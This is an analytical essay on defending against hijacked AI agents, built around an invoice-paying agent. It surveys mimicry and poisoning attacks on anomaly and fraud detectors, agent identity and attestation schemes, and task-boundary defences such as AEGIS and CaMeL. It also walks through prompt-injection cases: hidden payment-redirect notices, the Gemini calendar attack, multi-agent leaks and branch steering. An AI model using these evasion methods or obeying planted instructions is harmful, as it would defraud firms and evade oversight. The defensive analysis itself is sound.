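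A shift that large would cause trouble for the attacker, because with the mean at €1,600 the detector would flag every payment under €1,000, which is half of the firm's real payments. Kloft and Laskov analysed a safeguard that responds to such false alarms. When they exceed a set rate, it restores an earlier profile and stops the learning. With that rate at 1%, an attacker who controls 10% of the payments can raise the ceiling by at most €73 on average, even allowing for the legitimate payments that drop out of the profile. The invoice detector would be easier to poison if it also recalculated its standard deviation, because payments near the ceiling would widen the accepted range.

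Kloft and Laskov tested poisoning on real web requests. They trained a detector on 250 requests and gave the attacker full control of the new data. For 20 kinds of attack, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of the training points before the detector accepted the attack.

For a hijacked agent, the share ν depends on how the attacker got in. A supplier who plants instructions in its own invoices influences a few of the 50 daily payments, so it can't move the baseline far. Someone who has altered the agent's software could adjust every payment, although real suppliers would complain if they received the wrong amount.

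Evidence from banks is more recent. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) reports that most attacks targeted static detectors, and that work on detectors that learn continuously was still mainly theoretical. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) then tested poisoning attacks on fraud detectors using two real bank data sets. The attacks worked even when the attacker had minimal knowledge of the detector. They also showed that training the detector in advance on evasive transactions could reduce the amount stolen, in the best case by 100%.

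### Why an agent is a better imitator

Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, can estimate the profile from similar machines, and can take control without raising an alarm. Few masqueraders meet these conditions, but a hijacked agent often already has what it needs to imitate its principal.

| What imitation takes | Masquerader with a stolen password | Hijacked invoice agent |
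|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of past behaviour | Has to guess or watch the owner | Has the payment history and past emails |
| Contacts | Has to find out whom the owner deals with | Has the supplier list |
| Tools and location | Often an unfamiliar machine | The usual tools on the usual server |
| Working hours | Has to learn them and keep to them | Runs on its normal schedule |
| Cover for harmful actions | Has to invent harmless activity | Makes about 50 real payments a day |

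The attacker's biggest advantage may be cover. Wagner and Soto's filler had to be generated by a program, and it did nothing useful. The agent's cover is the work the principal wants done, so an attacker can wait for an invoice that suits the fraud and let everything else proceed normally. Wagner and Soto also warned that a program may behave abnormally when it resumes normal work after an attack, but an agent that treats each invoice as a separate job can go on to the next one.

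The payment history matters because the bank learned the baseline wholly or largely from it. Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, built a tool that disguises frauds as normal transactions, and confirmed on data from a large Italian bank that such attacks are feasible. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which presents a newer attack on card-fraud detectors, notes that the main earlier studies assumed the fraudster had access to the customer's transaction history. An outsider would have to steal that history, but an agent that pays the bills probably needs it for its work.

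These advantages vary with the type of takeover, and a thief who has only copied the agent's key has few of them. In an instruction hijack, the attacker may never see the history and has to rely on the agent to apply it, for instance by telling it to keep to the supplier's usual amounts. The history never shows which features the bank's detector records or where its thresholds are, so even an attacker who knows what is normal for the principal has to guess at A.

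An agent with a narrow routine also has a smaller A than most people do. A person may pay bills at midnight or in an odd order, and a baseline has to allow for this. A detector can be stricter with the invoice agent, though not with an agent that investigates failed computing jobs. Both the advantages and this drawback are inferences from experiments on server programs, network traffic and bank transactions that did not include agents built on language models.

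### Recording more detail

The obvious reply to Wagner and Soto is to record more, so that A shrinks and fewer attacks fit inside it. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a detector that ignores the order of calls and models their arguments. One of its models learns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the length of, say, a file name. For a name of length l that is longer than average, it calculates

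p = σ² / (l − μ)²

which is an upper limit on the probability of a deviation that large, whatever the distribution. If names average 30 characters with a standard deviation of 10, a name of 230 characters scores 100 / 40,000, or 0.25%. Padding the name only makes it longer and lowers the score further.

Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, report that an earlier detector that also recorded arguments caught the attack on pH, because filler calls often have very odd arguments. But Mutz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect an attack whose arguments are indistinguishable from normal ones. A fraudster's account number, for example, has the same length and format as a supplier's.

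A detector that distinguishes more actions can also need far more training data to see the legitimate pairs. The toy invoice detector has five actions and therefore 25 possible pairs. If it distinguishes payments to 40 suppliers, it has 44 actions and 1,936 possible pairs. Inoue and Somayaji found that published false alarm rates appeared to rise roughly in line with the number of states a detector distinguishes, although they say the published data made this hard to determine.

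Somayaji, who had helped to create pH, and Inoue argue that researchers had given mimicry too much weight. They say that only one of the attacks in the original tests of system-call detection could reasonably have been disguised this way. Most of the others misused features the program already had. A profile learned from past use can detect such attacks because it covers only what the program normally does, not everything it can do. This is also the main reason to keep a baseline for an agent whose permissions are broader than its daily work. Inoue and Somayaji recommend several simple profiles, each based on something different, instead of one complicated profile. For the invoice agent, these could be separate profiles of amounts, payees and the order of steps.

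### Keeping the detector secret

A defender could also try to stop the attacker from working out what A contains. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo did this in *Anagram* for a detector of malicious network packets. The detector stores every short byte sequence it finds in normal traffic and scores a packet by the share of its sequences that are new. When the researchers padded attacks with long addresses from the target's own website, at least 15% to 20% of the sequences still had to carry the attack, and the detector caught every attack. In the worst case, it wrongly flagged about 0.1% of normal packets.

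More padding would dilute the score further, so Anagram uses a secret mask to divide each packet into two parts. It scores the parts separately and keeps the higher score. For example, a packet with 50 new sequences out of 1,000 scores 5%. If the mask puts 40 of them into a part with 500 sequences, that part scores 8%. An attacker who doesn't know the mask can't tell where to put the padding.

The mask left the average false alarm rate about the same, but the rate varied more from one mask to another. Wang and colleagues also say that if an attacker puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data, catching everything might require a threshold so low that it flags 10% to 25% of all packets. They suggest sending the flagged packets to a slower, closely monitored server that can handle them safely. A payment firm could perhaps hold suspicious payments in a similar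 way, but only if someone had time to check them.

*Randomized anagram revisited* describes how an adversary who can send chosen inputs for a short time can recover the secret mask. Knowing the mask makes evasion easier than it would be without randomisation, although the paper also offers a simple countermeasure. *KIDS* (Mrdovic and Drazenovic, 2010) proposed a similar detector that analyses packets with a secret key, so that attackers could not imitate normal traffic even if they knew the method. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) then presented attacks designed to recover the key.

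An attacker who can send invoices to an agent can run experiments of the same kind, by varying the invoices and watching which ones the firm pays. Each failure might alert the staff, so this is riskier than probing a network detector. But keeping the detector's workings secret may not achieve much, even when the secret holds. Carminati, Polino and Zanero (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, attacked several fraud detectors using data from two real banks, and gave the attacker different amounts of knowledge. Between 60% and 100% of the attacks evaded detection, depending on the detector. More knowledge did not help the attacker much until the attacker had complete knowledge.

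### Goals that cannot be disguised

Sometimes A ∩ M is empty, as in Wagner and Soto's first search. The attacker then has to give up or settle for another goal. Wagner and Soto's second search succeeded because an intruder might accept a single harmful change almost as readily as full control of the server. If the detector records which projects the agent uses, an attacker who needs one particular file from a project the agent has never opened has no such alternative.

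Payment fraud leaves more room for detection. If the bank holds every first payment to a new account, an attacker can't divert an invoice payment to their own account without triggering the hold. But a dishonest supplier's bill for goods nobody ordered would still get past the bank if the price was normal.

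## The case for verifying the agent separately from its user

Behavioural detection infers who controls an account from the account's activity. The third camp in the dispute wants the service to require proof of three separate facts instead before acting on a request: who authorised the action, which agent is performing it, and whether that agent is intact. For a supplier payment, the bank would verify that the firm's treasurer authorised the invoice agent to pay suppliers, that this agent requested the payment, and that it is running the software the firm approved.

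Services often learn much less than this. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* describes a common shortcut in which an agent works inside the session of the user who launched it. The agent has all of the user's permissions, and the logs record its actions as the user's. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the reverse problem on the open web, where agents are intermediaries that hide the user from the server. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) summarises the company's reasoning that a site could once block intermediaries and ask people to connect directly, but that this stops working when most of its traffic comes from agents. Both sources of the argument have a commercial interest in it, since Kalyanasundaram works for WSO2, an identity-software vendor, and Cloudflare filters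 traffic for websites.

Separate names would help behavioural detection too. Suppose the treasurer also pays one €20,000 bill a day from the account that the agent uses. If the bank can't tell the two apart, the day's 51 payments have a mean of about €1,373 and a standard deviation of about €2,642, so a threshold of three standard deviations allows payments of up to about €9,300. The bank could hold the agent to its own ceiling of €1,600 if each payment showed whether the agent or the treasurer made it. Kalyanasundaram recommends this kind of monitoring, with a separate baseline for each agent.

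### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

A program usually proves its authority to a service with a token, a signed message specifying whom it concerns and what it permits. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to trade one token for another. It extends OAuth, the protocol many services use to give a program limited access to a user's account. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the extension in 2020 as RFC 8693.

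Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates the treasurer holds a token naming only the treasurer, and the bank has no means of telling that an agent is using it. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both parties. The exchange works as follows:

1. The agent sends two tokens to an authorisation server, one representing the treasurer and one representing itself.
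2. The server validates both. The treasurer's token may contain a field listing who may act for the treasurer, and the server can check that the agent is on it.
3. The server issues a new token with the treasurer as its subject and the agent in a field called "act", the actor claim. The token also states where it is valid, when it expires and what it allows.
4. The bank checks the server's signature and reads both names.

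The new token can be limited in scope and duration. In one example in RFC 8693, it works with a single service for one minute. But many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so naming the agent in the token doesn't by itself prove that the agent sent the request.

Delegation also becomes harder to control when agents call other agents. The token can record the whole chain by nesting one actor claim inside another, but under RFC 8693 a service must base its decision only on the subject and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". In Li's example of three agents that together leak protected data, a service judging the last agent's request would have to disregard the first agent, even if the attacker had reached that one. Authority can also be hard to withdraw, because cancelling the treasurer's original token does not necessarily cancel the tokens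 that the agent obtained with it.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out a more basic problem. The existing specifications don't represent the actor consistently across token types. They also provide no common way to state what kind of thing the actor is, such as an agent or an ordinary program.

### Requests that carry a signature

Many agents have no account or prior relationship with the sites they visit. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that such agents sign their web requests, in a scheme known as Web Bot Auth. The agent's provider generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address. Each request carries a signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the address of the public key. The site fetches the key, checks the signature and can keep the key for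 later requests.

A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the message, and Meunier and Major claim no more than that. It doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Delegation is outside the protocol's scope.

The signature can also cover as little as the site's name and the address of the key. Anyone who observes such a request can then reuse its signature for a different page or action on the same site until the signature expires, which Meunier and Major recommend should happen within 24 hours. A payment request would normally carry the amount and account number in its body, which the signature covers only if the agent adds a hash of the body. Meunier and Major made the hash optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, but a bank would have to require it.

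The signer may not be the agent's owner either. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a scheme for agents directed by end users, in which the platform that hosts the agent signs its requests. The site can then recognise the platform, but thousands of people may use it. According to Rijo, Cloudflare now offers sites a hashed user ID, which lets them act against one abusive account without blocking the agent's other users.

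### How remote attestation works

Tokens and signatures identify an agent but do not show whether someone has altered it. Remote attestation is meant to show that. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual vocabulary for attestation. The IETF published it in 2023 as RFC 9334, which is an informational document and not a standard.

| Role | What it does | In the invoice case |
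|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The server that runs the agent |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester's hardware can produce reliable evidence | The maker of the server's security chip |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values to expect from sound software | The agent's developer |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those values and signs a result | A checking service that the bank trusts |
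| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The bank |

The evidence consists largely of measurements. To measure a program, the attester computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. Something trustworthy has to take the measurement, since an altered program could simply report the hash of the original. In the example from Birkholz and colleagues, a device therefore builds up its evidence in layers:

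1. Code in read-only memory, which malware can't easily change, measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system.
2. The bootloader starts and measures the kernel, the core of the operating system.
3. The kernel starts and can measure an application, such as the invoice agent with its configuration and tools.

Each layer measures the next one before it runs. If an attacker has altered the agent's payment tool, its hash no longer matches the developer's, provided the measurements include that tool. (AEGIS, the system that Li, Niu and colleagues proposed, has something called "behavioural attestation", but it checks the agent's actions and not its software.)

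The result can reach the bank in two ways. In the passport model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier in advance and shows it to the bank. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer. With a passport, the server can show the same result to other services without another check, but its state may have changed since the verifier issued the result.

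To check that the evidence is recent, the verifier can send an unpredictable number for the server to include in what it signs. This proves that the server signed the evidence after receiving the number, but the measurements may be much older, because a server can store the values from start-up and sign them later. Birkholz and colleagues add that the server's state can always change immediately after it produces the evidence, so a check can only limit how out of date the evidence is. If an agent runs for weeks, the hash might describe the program as it was before it read its last thousand invoices.

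Passing the check doesn't authorise anything by itself. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that would not want every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer on its network. The bank would likewise need to know that the server belongs to the firm and that the treasurer had delegated authority to the agent.

### Running the agent in protected hardware

Attestation is stronger if hardware protects the agent while it runs. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that isolates its code and data from the rest of the machine. It can also hold signing keys that other programs can't read.

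A firm could combine the two by releasing its secrets only to software that passes verification. Birkholz and colleagues describe this arrangement for confidential data such as payroll records, and it would work the same way for a bank key. The agent starts inside the protected area, a verifier checks its measurements, and the firm's key server releases the key only after the agent passes. Someone who copied the agent's files would not get the key, and an altered agent would fail the check.

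However, the protected area may not contain the whole agent. If the invoice agent sends its prompts to a language model on another company's servers, measuring the firm's server provides no information about that model. *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, an Unmitigated Risk blog post that argues for attesting agents, therefore lists signatures from the model's provider among the evidence a verifier could use.

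### What the proposals bind

The main proposals differ in what they attach to an agent's identity. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) attaches the model and the tools. Zhou is concerned about agents that gain new powers while their credentials stay the same. For example, a coding agent certified to write and test code might pick up a web browser from a plugin marketplace.

Zhou's certificate names the model's provider, the model and its version. It also contains a hash of the list of tools, with each tool's identifier, version, code hash and permissions. When the agent asks for access, the verifier computes the hash again from the current list and refuses if the two differ:

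H(now) = H(certificate)

The firm then has to authorise the agent again after any change to its tools. For closed-source tools, however, Zhou hashes only the public description (the name, version and interface), so the operator could change what a tool does without changing the hash. The email connector that leaked Postmark messages would have failed the check only if the hash covered its code.

The certificate gives only the model's name, so Zhou needs another way to detect a substitute. One option is for a verifier to rerun some of the agent's recorded requests on the declared model and compare the answers. If a substitute would answer noticeably differently on a share ε of requests, it passes n independent checks with probability (1 − ε)^n. A verifier that accepts a risk α of being fooled can conclude after n passes that

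ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 5%, 100 passes limit the share to about 3%. The comparison needs some tolerance because a model may not give the same answer twice. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold spread in how consistently they repeated their answers.

*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) binds a key to one running copy of an agent. Two copies of the same program therefore get different identities, and the firm can cancel one without logging the treasurer out or disabling the other copy. The agent carries a signed "passport" that names its principal and the authority that issued it, and it signs every operation separately. Using the treasurer's own OAuth token as the agent's identity would break Sharif's requirements, because cancelling the token would affect both the treasurer and the agent.

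*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) ties each top-tier identity to a physical security chip or token, so creating a thousand of them takes a thousand devices. This makes it expensive to invent large numbers of fake agents, but it doesn't verify the model or its behaviour. Drake calls the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department". Agents without such hardware, including many that run in cloud containers, can register at a lower level of trust.

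| Proposal | What it ties together | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | User, current agent and permitted scope | Proposed standard since 2020 |
| Birkholz and colleagues | A device and the measured state of its software | Informational document since 2023 |
| Meunier and Major | A signing key and a web address | Working-group draft, expires 5 March 2027 |
| Sharif | One running agent, its key, its principal and an issuer | Individual draft, expires 27 February 2027 |
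| Drake | A permanent identity and a physical device | Individual draft, version 01 expired 16 October 2026 |
| McGuinness | User and agent, in a consistent form across token types | Individual draft, version 00 expired 1 November 2026 |
| Zhou | A key, a named model and a hash of the tools | Research paper, March 2026 |

Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire within six months, and an individual draft has no endorsement from the IETF. Web Bot Auth is the furthest along of the new drafts, since a working group adopted it in August 2026. Kalyanasundaram favours extending existing standards before inventing new ones, and reports that the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, took a similar view in a 2025 white paper. Cloudflare has formed a coalition to take its ideas on delegation to standards bodies but, according to Rijo, has not named the members. Cloudflare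 (2026) has also announced wallets that will give agents a verifiable identity and a means of paying.

### Which takeovers the proofs expose

The table tests each proof against the three ways of taking over the invoice agent. "Passes" means that the attacker's payment satisfies the check.

| Proof | Credential theft | Software tampering | Instruction hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token naming user and agent | Passes until the token expires | Passes | Passes |
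| Signed request | Passes if the thief copied the signing key | Passes | Passes |
| Signing key that can't leave the hardware | Fails from any other machine | Passes if the altered agent can still use the key | Passes |
| Attested software measurements | Fails if the evidence must come from the firm's own server | Fails if the measurements cover the altered part | Passes |
| Hash of the tool list | Passes if the thief has the key and presents the approved list | Fails if the hash covers the altered tool's code | Passes |

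The most useful step against theft is to make a credential work only with a key that the thief can't copy. The attacker then has to operate from the firm's own server, where intrusion detection might detect them. Relying on software measurements alone would be weaker, because the thief could run an identical copy of the approved software on other genuine hardware.

Attestation adds the most when an attacker has tampered with the agent. A behavioural baseline can expose the alteration only once the agent does something unusual, whereas a mismatched hash exposes it before the agent has paid anyone, even if the attacker plans to imitate the agent's past payments perfectly. This works only if the measurements cover every part that matters and the attacker does not alter the program in memory after the last measurement.

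Neither kind of proof detects an instruction hijack. When a notice hidden in an invoice redirects a payment to an attacker, the treasurer did authorise the agent, the agent did send the payment, and its software is intact.

The proposals mostly acknowledge this. Sharif puts prompt injection outside the framework's threat model. In Zhou's scheme, conversation history and other context don't affect the hash. Zhou reports detecting seven attack scenarios in real time with no false positives, but the scheme only traces injected instructions after the event. Rerunning requests wouldn't help either, since the declared model would read the same poisoned invoice and probably make the same payment.

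Kalyanasundaram is more optimistic and cites a May 2025 demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in a public issue on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and got an AI assistant to leak data from the user's private repositories. Kalyanasundaram blames the lack of an identity and permission boundary around the agent, and argues that narrow, single-purpose tokens would have limited the attack. That seems right, but the benefit would have come from the narrow permissions, because an assistant with its own attested identity and access to the same repositories could have leaked the same data.

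Even companies that promote agent identity still monitor behaviour. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) acknowledges that identity alone doesn't guarantee responsible conduct, and introduces continuous checks on whether verified bots follow sites' crawling rules and requests to slow down.

### Checking again during the task

Defenders of attestation can reply that the agent should prove its state repeatedly. The bank could require fresh evidence before every payment, or only before large ones. This would shorten the time in which an attacker could use an altered agent, as long as the server took new measurements each time instead of signing the old ones again.

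Speed should not be much of an obstacle. Zhou's basic check takes 97 microseconds. In tests with real language models on chains of 5 to 20 agents, the whole system increased running time by less than 0.02%. Fresh hardware measurements may take longer, but the invoice agent makes only 50 payments a day.

Repeating the measurement doesn't help against an instruction hijack, because the hijack doesn't change anything the server measures. Having the server also measure the agent's context, including everything it has read, wouldn't solve the problem. The context changes with every invoice, and nobody could supply the expected hash of a text that has just arrived. A hash can show that the text changed, but not whether the change was malicious.

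### A new identity for each task

Unmitigated Risk proposes that an agent should receive a new identity for each task, after attestation, and lose it when the task ends. In the post's example, the credential lasts 30 minutes and allows two kinds of action. At 50 payments in an eight-hour day, the invoice agent would normally make about three payments before such a credential stolen from it expired.

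The post's main evidence is an attack on Google's assistant Gemini. Researchers at Tel Aviv University put instructions in a calendar invitation, and Gemini stored them in its memory when the user asked for a summary of the day. Days later the user typed "thanks", and Gemini operated devices in the user's home. If each task had had its own identity and permissions, Gemini would not have had authority over the devices when replying to "thanks".

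A new credential doesn't remove instructions already in the agent's memory. The firm would also have to clear that memory or keep each task's memory separate, but the invoice agent needs to remember its suppliers. The notice hidden in an invoice doesn't depend on memory, since the agent reads it and makes the payment within the same task.

Temporary identities could also weaken behavioural detection, which depends on history. If the bank treated every identity as a new agent, it would have nothing to compare the payment with. However, the identities in the post contain the user's name and a session number, so a bank could still group them by user. Drake's design instead uses permanent identities that keep their reputation. A detector then has a long history to work with, but an attacker who hijacks a well-regarded agent also benefits from its reputation.

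### Who runs the verifier, and what it learns

Issuing identities this often makes the firm rely heavily on the verifier. Mark Novak, commenting on the Unmitigated Risk post, warns that it would need to be fast, secure and probably available 99.9999% of the time, which allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year. If the verifier fails, the firm either stops paying its suppliers or pays them without the check.

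The bank is unlikely to do the checking itself. In a draft on reference values in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect every relying party to be able to appraise the evidence. A verifier needs current reference values for every approved version of the agent, and each software update creates new ones. If these values are out of date, an uncompromised agent fails the check.

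Someone else must therefore run the verifier, and the proposals disagree about who. Drake would have competing registrars, accredited by a central authority, check the hardware. Sharif would let a firm run its own issuing authority, or let several firms recognise each other's. A bank that relied on a firm's own verifier would be trusting the organisation whose systems the attacker may have entered. An independent verifier avoids this but becomes a valuable target, since an attacker who controlled it could approve any agent. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party could require the verifier to attest its own software first, but someone would then have to check that evidence too.

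The verifier also learns a lot about the firm. Evidence reveals which software a machine runs, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows a device has weak firmware can target it more effectively. A tool list may reveal business secrets. Zhou's enhanced version lets an agent prove that it meets a condition without revealing the whole certificate, but the check takes 13.8 milliseconds instead of 97 microseconds. Direct anonymous attestation shows only that a device belongs to a large approved group. This protects privacy well, but the service can't keep a baseline for each agent because it can't tell them apart.

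### Proving where the instructions came from

Attesting the instructions as well as the software addresses instruction hijacks more directly. Unmitigated Risk proposes that the agent state whom it acts for, which conversation led to the request and what it may do. The agent's hardware would then include a hash of these statements in the data it signs, so nobody could change them afterwards.

This protects the record but doesn't make it true. The post describes the statements as things the agent asserts but cannot independently verify, and Sharif warns that a compromised agent can issue statements that are "cryptographically valid but semantically false". A hijacked invoice agent could sign a false declaration that it was paying a supplier as instructed, and might even have been tricked into treating the declaration as true.

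The treasurer could sign the instruction instead, which would stop anyone from forging it but wouldn't make the model ignore other instructions in the documents it reads. To follow an instruction such as "pay the invoices that match an order", the agent takes the amount and the account number from documents that the treasurer has never seen. Zhou's log stores hashes of each step's inputs and outputs, so investigators can find where the poisoned text entered, but by then the bank has already paid.

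The firm could require suppliers to sign their invoices too. A notice inserted by an outsider would then fail the check, but a dishonest supplier could sign its own fraudulent invoice and pass. To refuse that payment, the bank would need a signed statement from the treasurer listing the orders, accounts and amounts the agent may pay.

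## The case for limiting the agent to its task

The fourth camp in the dispute wants a monitor, the agent's own software or the bank to check important actions against a task boundary, such as a signed list of the orders, accounts and amounts that the agent may pay. The test is whether the current task permits the action, not whether the action is usual for the account.

Limiting the agent to its task removes much of what an imitator gains. A baseline derives A, Wagner and Soto's set of accepted traces, from past activity, so an attacker with the payment history can estimate what A contains. A task boundary replaces A with a set P of actions the task permits. If P allows payments to only 40 listed accounts, the bank refuses a €1,000 payment to any other account, however well the attacker has copied the firm's habits.

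P can still overlap with M, the traces that achieve the attacker's goal. A boundary that allows any payment under €1,600 to a listed supplier also allows one that the firm doesn't owe. The approach therefore depends on how closely P can match the work and whether the enforcing system has access to the relevant details.

### How AEGIS works

Li and colleagues designed AEGIS for shared computing clusters. It works in five steps:

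1. The user writes a profile of what the job may do, picks a template, or lets a language model infer a profile from the task description. Profiles cover files, network addresses, tools, running time and memory, and the movement of data between projects. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in the cluster's scheduler, so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.
2. A small program in the operating system's kernel records the agent's system calls when it opens, reads or writes files, connects to the network, sends data or starts another program.
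3. Every second, the machine sends a signed summary to a central verifier. It lists the files accessed and the amount of data moved, and includes a hash of the state of the agent's process.
4. The verifier compares the summary with the profile. It also looks for links between agents. If one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards, the verifier raises an alert for a possible covert channel.
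5. The response depends on the severity of the violation. AEGIS slows the job down, cuts off its access to shared storage, suspends it, or terminates it and revokes its credentials.

In Li's debugging example, the profile would include project A's files and exclude project B's. AEGIS would flag the agent once a summary included a file from project B.

### What the tests of AEGIS establish

Li and colleagues tested one attack from each of four classes: a poisoned file in shared storage, text that another user's job had left in a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool, and agents that cooperated to leak data. On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. The delay was this long because the machine reported once a second and the researchers launched the attacks halfway between reports. When the machine reported every ten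 seconds, the delay was five seconds.

Li and colleagues also replayed the attacks against four simpler defences. Network data-loss prevention, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks. Analytics that examined each agent's behaviour separately caught none, which fits the argument that a hijacked agent can look normal. However, Li and colleagues built these comparison systems themselves, and four attacks are a small sample.

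With only rules about which file paths were permitted, AEGIS caught none of the attacks. The full version has four specialised checks: limits on data volume, detection of sensitive files, correlation between agents, and a list of known injection patterns. Removing any one of them let exactly one attack through.

The pattern list is off by default, and without it AEGIS missed the compromised tool in this test, so three out of four is a fairer figure for its performance without pattern matching. Relying on the list is also awkward because Li and colleagues criticise other defences for depending on known patterns, which attackers can evade by obfuscation.

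Li and colleagues call the constraints evasion-resistant because disguise can't make a forbidden action permitted. But they report no attack adapted to the constraints. An adaptive attacker might read only the project's own files and send them out in the agent's normal messages to its language model, keeping below the volume limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and that an action that falls into one of its gaps doesn't count as a violation.

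The evidence on false alarms is also thin. AEGIS raised no alerts during six legitimate workflows with 42 actions between them. If p is the true false positive rate per action and the actions are independent, the chance of no alerts is (1 − p)^42. This stays above 5% until

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 0.07

so the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. Actions in the same workflow share a profile and probably aren't independent. Counting the six workflows instead, up to 39% of workflows could raise an alert.

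AEGIS would only partly protect the invoice agent. It could detect the agent opening the payroll folder or contacting an unknown server. But when the agent connects to the bank, the monitor records the connection and the amount of data sent, but not the account number inside the encrypted message. Half a second is also long enough to send a payment. Stopping a diverted payment requires checking the account number before the money is sent.

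### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the limit inside the agent. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model never reads the untrusted material, so text planted there can't change the program.

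If the treasurer asks the invoice agent to pay today's invoices, the program might be:

1. Fetch the invoices.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the order number and amount from each one.
3. Look up the order, and stop if it isn't open or the amounts differ.
4. Take the supplier's account number from the firm's own register.
5. Pay.

A hidden notice about a change of bank can't add a step that updates the register. At worst, it makes the quarantined model extract the wrong order number or amount, and the third step catches many of these errors.

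If the program took the account number from the invoice, the agent would follow the same five steps and pay the attacker. To guard against this, CaMeL's interpreter also labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the labels against a policy before calling a tool. The firm could forbid any payment whose account number came from an email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what these checks block.

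In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive test, which AEGIS lacks. A language model rewrote the planted text over six rounds, given only whether each version had worked. Against CaMeL, no attack on banking tasks succeeded with any of five models, and at most 1.8% succeeded across banking, office messaging and travel. PIGuard, a filter that looks for malicious text, had blocked every standard attack, but 28% of the rewritten ones got past it when the agent used GPT-4o-mini. The attacker wasn't told which defence was in use, so one with that information might succeed more often.

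An agent defended by CaMeL completes fewer legitimate tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the completion rate fell by more than half with three of the five models. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it fell from 89.5% to 38.6%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, however, describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. The drop seems to be smaller with stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL lowered completion of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points with the strongest two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

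CaMeL also needs more preparation, because someone has to document the format of every tool response in advance. The privileged model needs this to write the code that handles a response before the tool returns it. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than lightweight defences because it generates whole programs. The delay would hardly matter when processing 50 invoices a day.

### When agents pass instructions to each other

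Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a security gap when several CaMeL agents work together. In their demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, planned accordingly and sent the email.

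The invoice agent's weakness would remain if its work were split between two agents, with one reading the mail and passing the text of an invoice to another that made payments. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source, if the agents can combine their tools freely, some request will carry untrusted text into another agent's instructions.

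Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One is the instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output. The other contains values such as an amount or account number, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to test the newest models.

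These experiments used no policies on the values passed to tools, so they show that planted text couldn't add a step to the plan, but not whether it could change an account number within a permitted step.

### Steering the agent down a permitted path

A fixed plan can contain branches, and an attacker may be able to influence which one the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a screen, calls this branch steering. For example, a fake button can lead the agent to take a dangerous branch that its plan allows.

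Suppose the invoice agent's plan includes the rule "if the supplier has changed banks, update the register before paying". A hidden notice can then trigger the update without adding anything to the plan. The agent would be carrying out the same sequence of actions that got past the detector in the mimicry example.

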